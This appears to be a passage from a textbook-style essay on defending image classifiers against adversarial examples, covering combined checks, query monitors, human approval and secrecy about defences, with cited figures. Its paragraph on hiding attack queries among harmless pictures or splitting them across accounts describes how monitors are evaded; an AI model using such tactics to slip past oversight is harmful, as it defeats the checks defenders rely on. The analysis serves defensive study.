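Combining security checks works well if they fail on different inputs. If each of two checks stops 90% of attacks and their failures are unrelated, 1% of attacks get past both. If each also blocks 1% of legitimate inputs, the two together block about 2%. But if the same trick gets past both, the second check adds false alarms and little protection.

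Combining models can also create new flaws. In the systems that Evtimov and colleagues examined, vulnerabilities often came from the code that combined the outputs of several models. When one model failed to reject an invalid input, later models had to process data they were never meant to handle. The researchers found a simpler check for video. An object designed to fool a camera usually worked in only some frames, so predictions that keep changing can be a sign of attack. Comparing frames causes a short delay, which matters less for a photo archive than for a moving car.

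Rate limits and monitoring work against attackers who need many tries. Evtimov and colleagues found that attackers rarely succeeded on the first try, even when they knew everything about the software and the model. They suggest that a system should stop responding after several suspicious inputs, much as a bank locks an account after several wrong passwords.

Eykholt, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses*, measured how well this can work. They ran 100 attacks of each of two types on a CIFAR-10 classifier, and without monitoring all of them eventually succeeded. They then tried three monitors that raise an alarm when a picture closely resembles one of the last 50, because an attack usually submits many slightly different versions of the same picture. Depending on the monitor, the number of attacks caught out of 100 was:

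| Attack | Standard model | Adversarially trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Uses the gradient | 51 to 65 | 87 to 94 |
| Uses only the model's outputs | 66 to 83 | 76 to 92 |

Attacks on the adversarially trained model took more tries to succeed, so the monitors caught more of them. A robust model and an external protection can therefore strengthen each other, though here adversarial training also lowered clean accuracy from 93.07% to 82.60%.

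An attacker who suspects that a monitor is in place can hide the attack among unrelated pictures. When Eykholt and colleagues inserted 35 rounds of harmless pictures between steps of the gradient attack, the number of attacks one monitor caught fell from 93 to 75, and with longer gaps nearly every attack succeeded. The attacker has to send many more queries, which takes time and may cost money. Attackers could also divide the queries among several accounts. To catch them, the monitor would have to compare pictures across all users, and it might then flag people who innocently submit similar ones.

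Even a low false alarm rate can be a nuisance for heavy users. If a monitor wrongly flags one harmless query in 1,000, a customer who sends 1,000 harmless queries a month has a 63% chance of at least one false alarm each month. Rate limits do not stop an attacker who develops an adversarial example on another model and submits it once, which is partly why Fenaux and colleagues chose to study such attacks.

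Human approval can stop an attack that has passed every automatic check. Raff and colleagues give the example of Microsoft's chatbot Tay, whose training data and updates nobody reviewed. They argue that such reviews would have been a small burden compared with the damage to Microsoft's reputation. But the purpose of the experiment was for Tay to pick up new ways of talking, and reviews would have slowed that down.

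The same kind of expected-loss calculation applies to approval. Suppose an employee spends a minute, worth 50 cents, checking each payment an agent makes, and catches 80% of fraudulent payments, which average $5,000. Checking every payment is worthwhile if at least one in 8,000 is fraudulent. A company could reduce the cost by requiring approval only when the agent pays someone for the first time, but an attacker who took over an existing supplier's account would avoid the check. People also make mistakes, and Gilmer and colleagues note that altered pictures can fool people who have little time to look.

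### Secrecy about defences

Secrecy seems to sacrifice less performance than any other protection, since it leaves the model's accuracy unchanged. The designers Evtimov and colleagues observed preferred to hide the details of their systems. This makes attacks harder, because an attacker without the model's parameters can only estimate the gradient. But secrecy also keeps out independent researchers who might find flaws before attackers do, and the hidden details can leak.

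Fenaux and colleagues studied a much smaller secret, which is only whether a model has any defence. Attackers do better if they develop their attack on the same type of model as the target. For one attack on ImageNet, the average error rates were:

| Attack developed on | Standard target | Robust target |
|---|---|---|
| A standard model | 58.16% | 30.01% |
| A robust model | 34.84% | 36.41% |

If the defender announces the choice, the robust model is better. The attacker then develops the attack on a robust model, and the error rate is 36.41%. A defender who says nothing can do slightly better by choosing at random, with a 21.53% chance of using the standard model. Both of the attacker's options then give the same result,

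0.2153 × 58.16% + 0.7847 × 30.01% = 0.2153 × 34.84% + 0.7847 × 36.41% = 36.07%,

so the secret is worth 0.34 percentage points to the defender.

Across nine attacks and two datasets, revealing whether the defender used a robust model helped the attacker in 11 of 18 cases, by between 0.02 and 1.04 points. When the attacker could also pick the best attack, this information made no difference on CIFAR-10 and helped by 0.18 points on ImageNet. Fenaux and colleagues conclude that transparency can conflict with security. Their results support this, but the conflict they measured is tiny. An attacker who doesn't know the defender's choice can guess that the model is robust and will usually be right, because a robust model is the defender's best choice most of the time.

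We can infer little from the result about what a company would risk by publishing more, such as the model's parameters or the design of its defence. The result also leaves out any benefit of openness. A customer who can't find out whether a model has a defence has no reason to pay extra for one, which is the problem Anderson described in the market for secure software.
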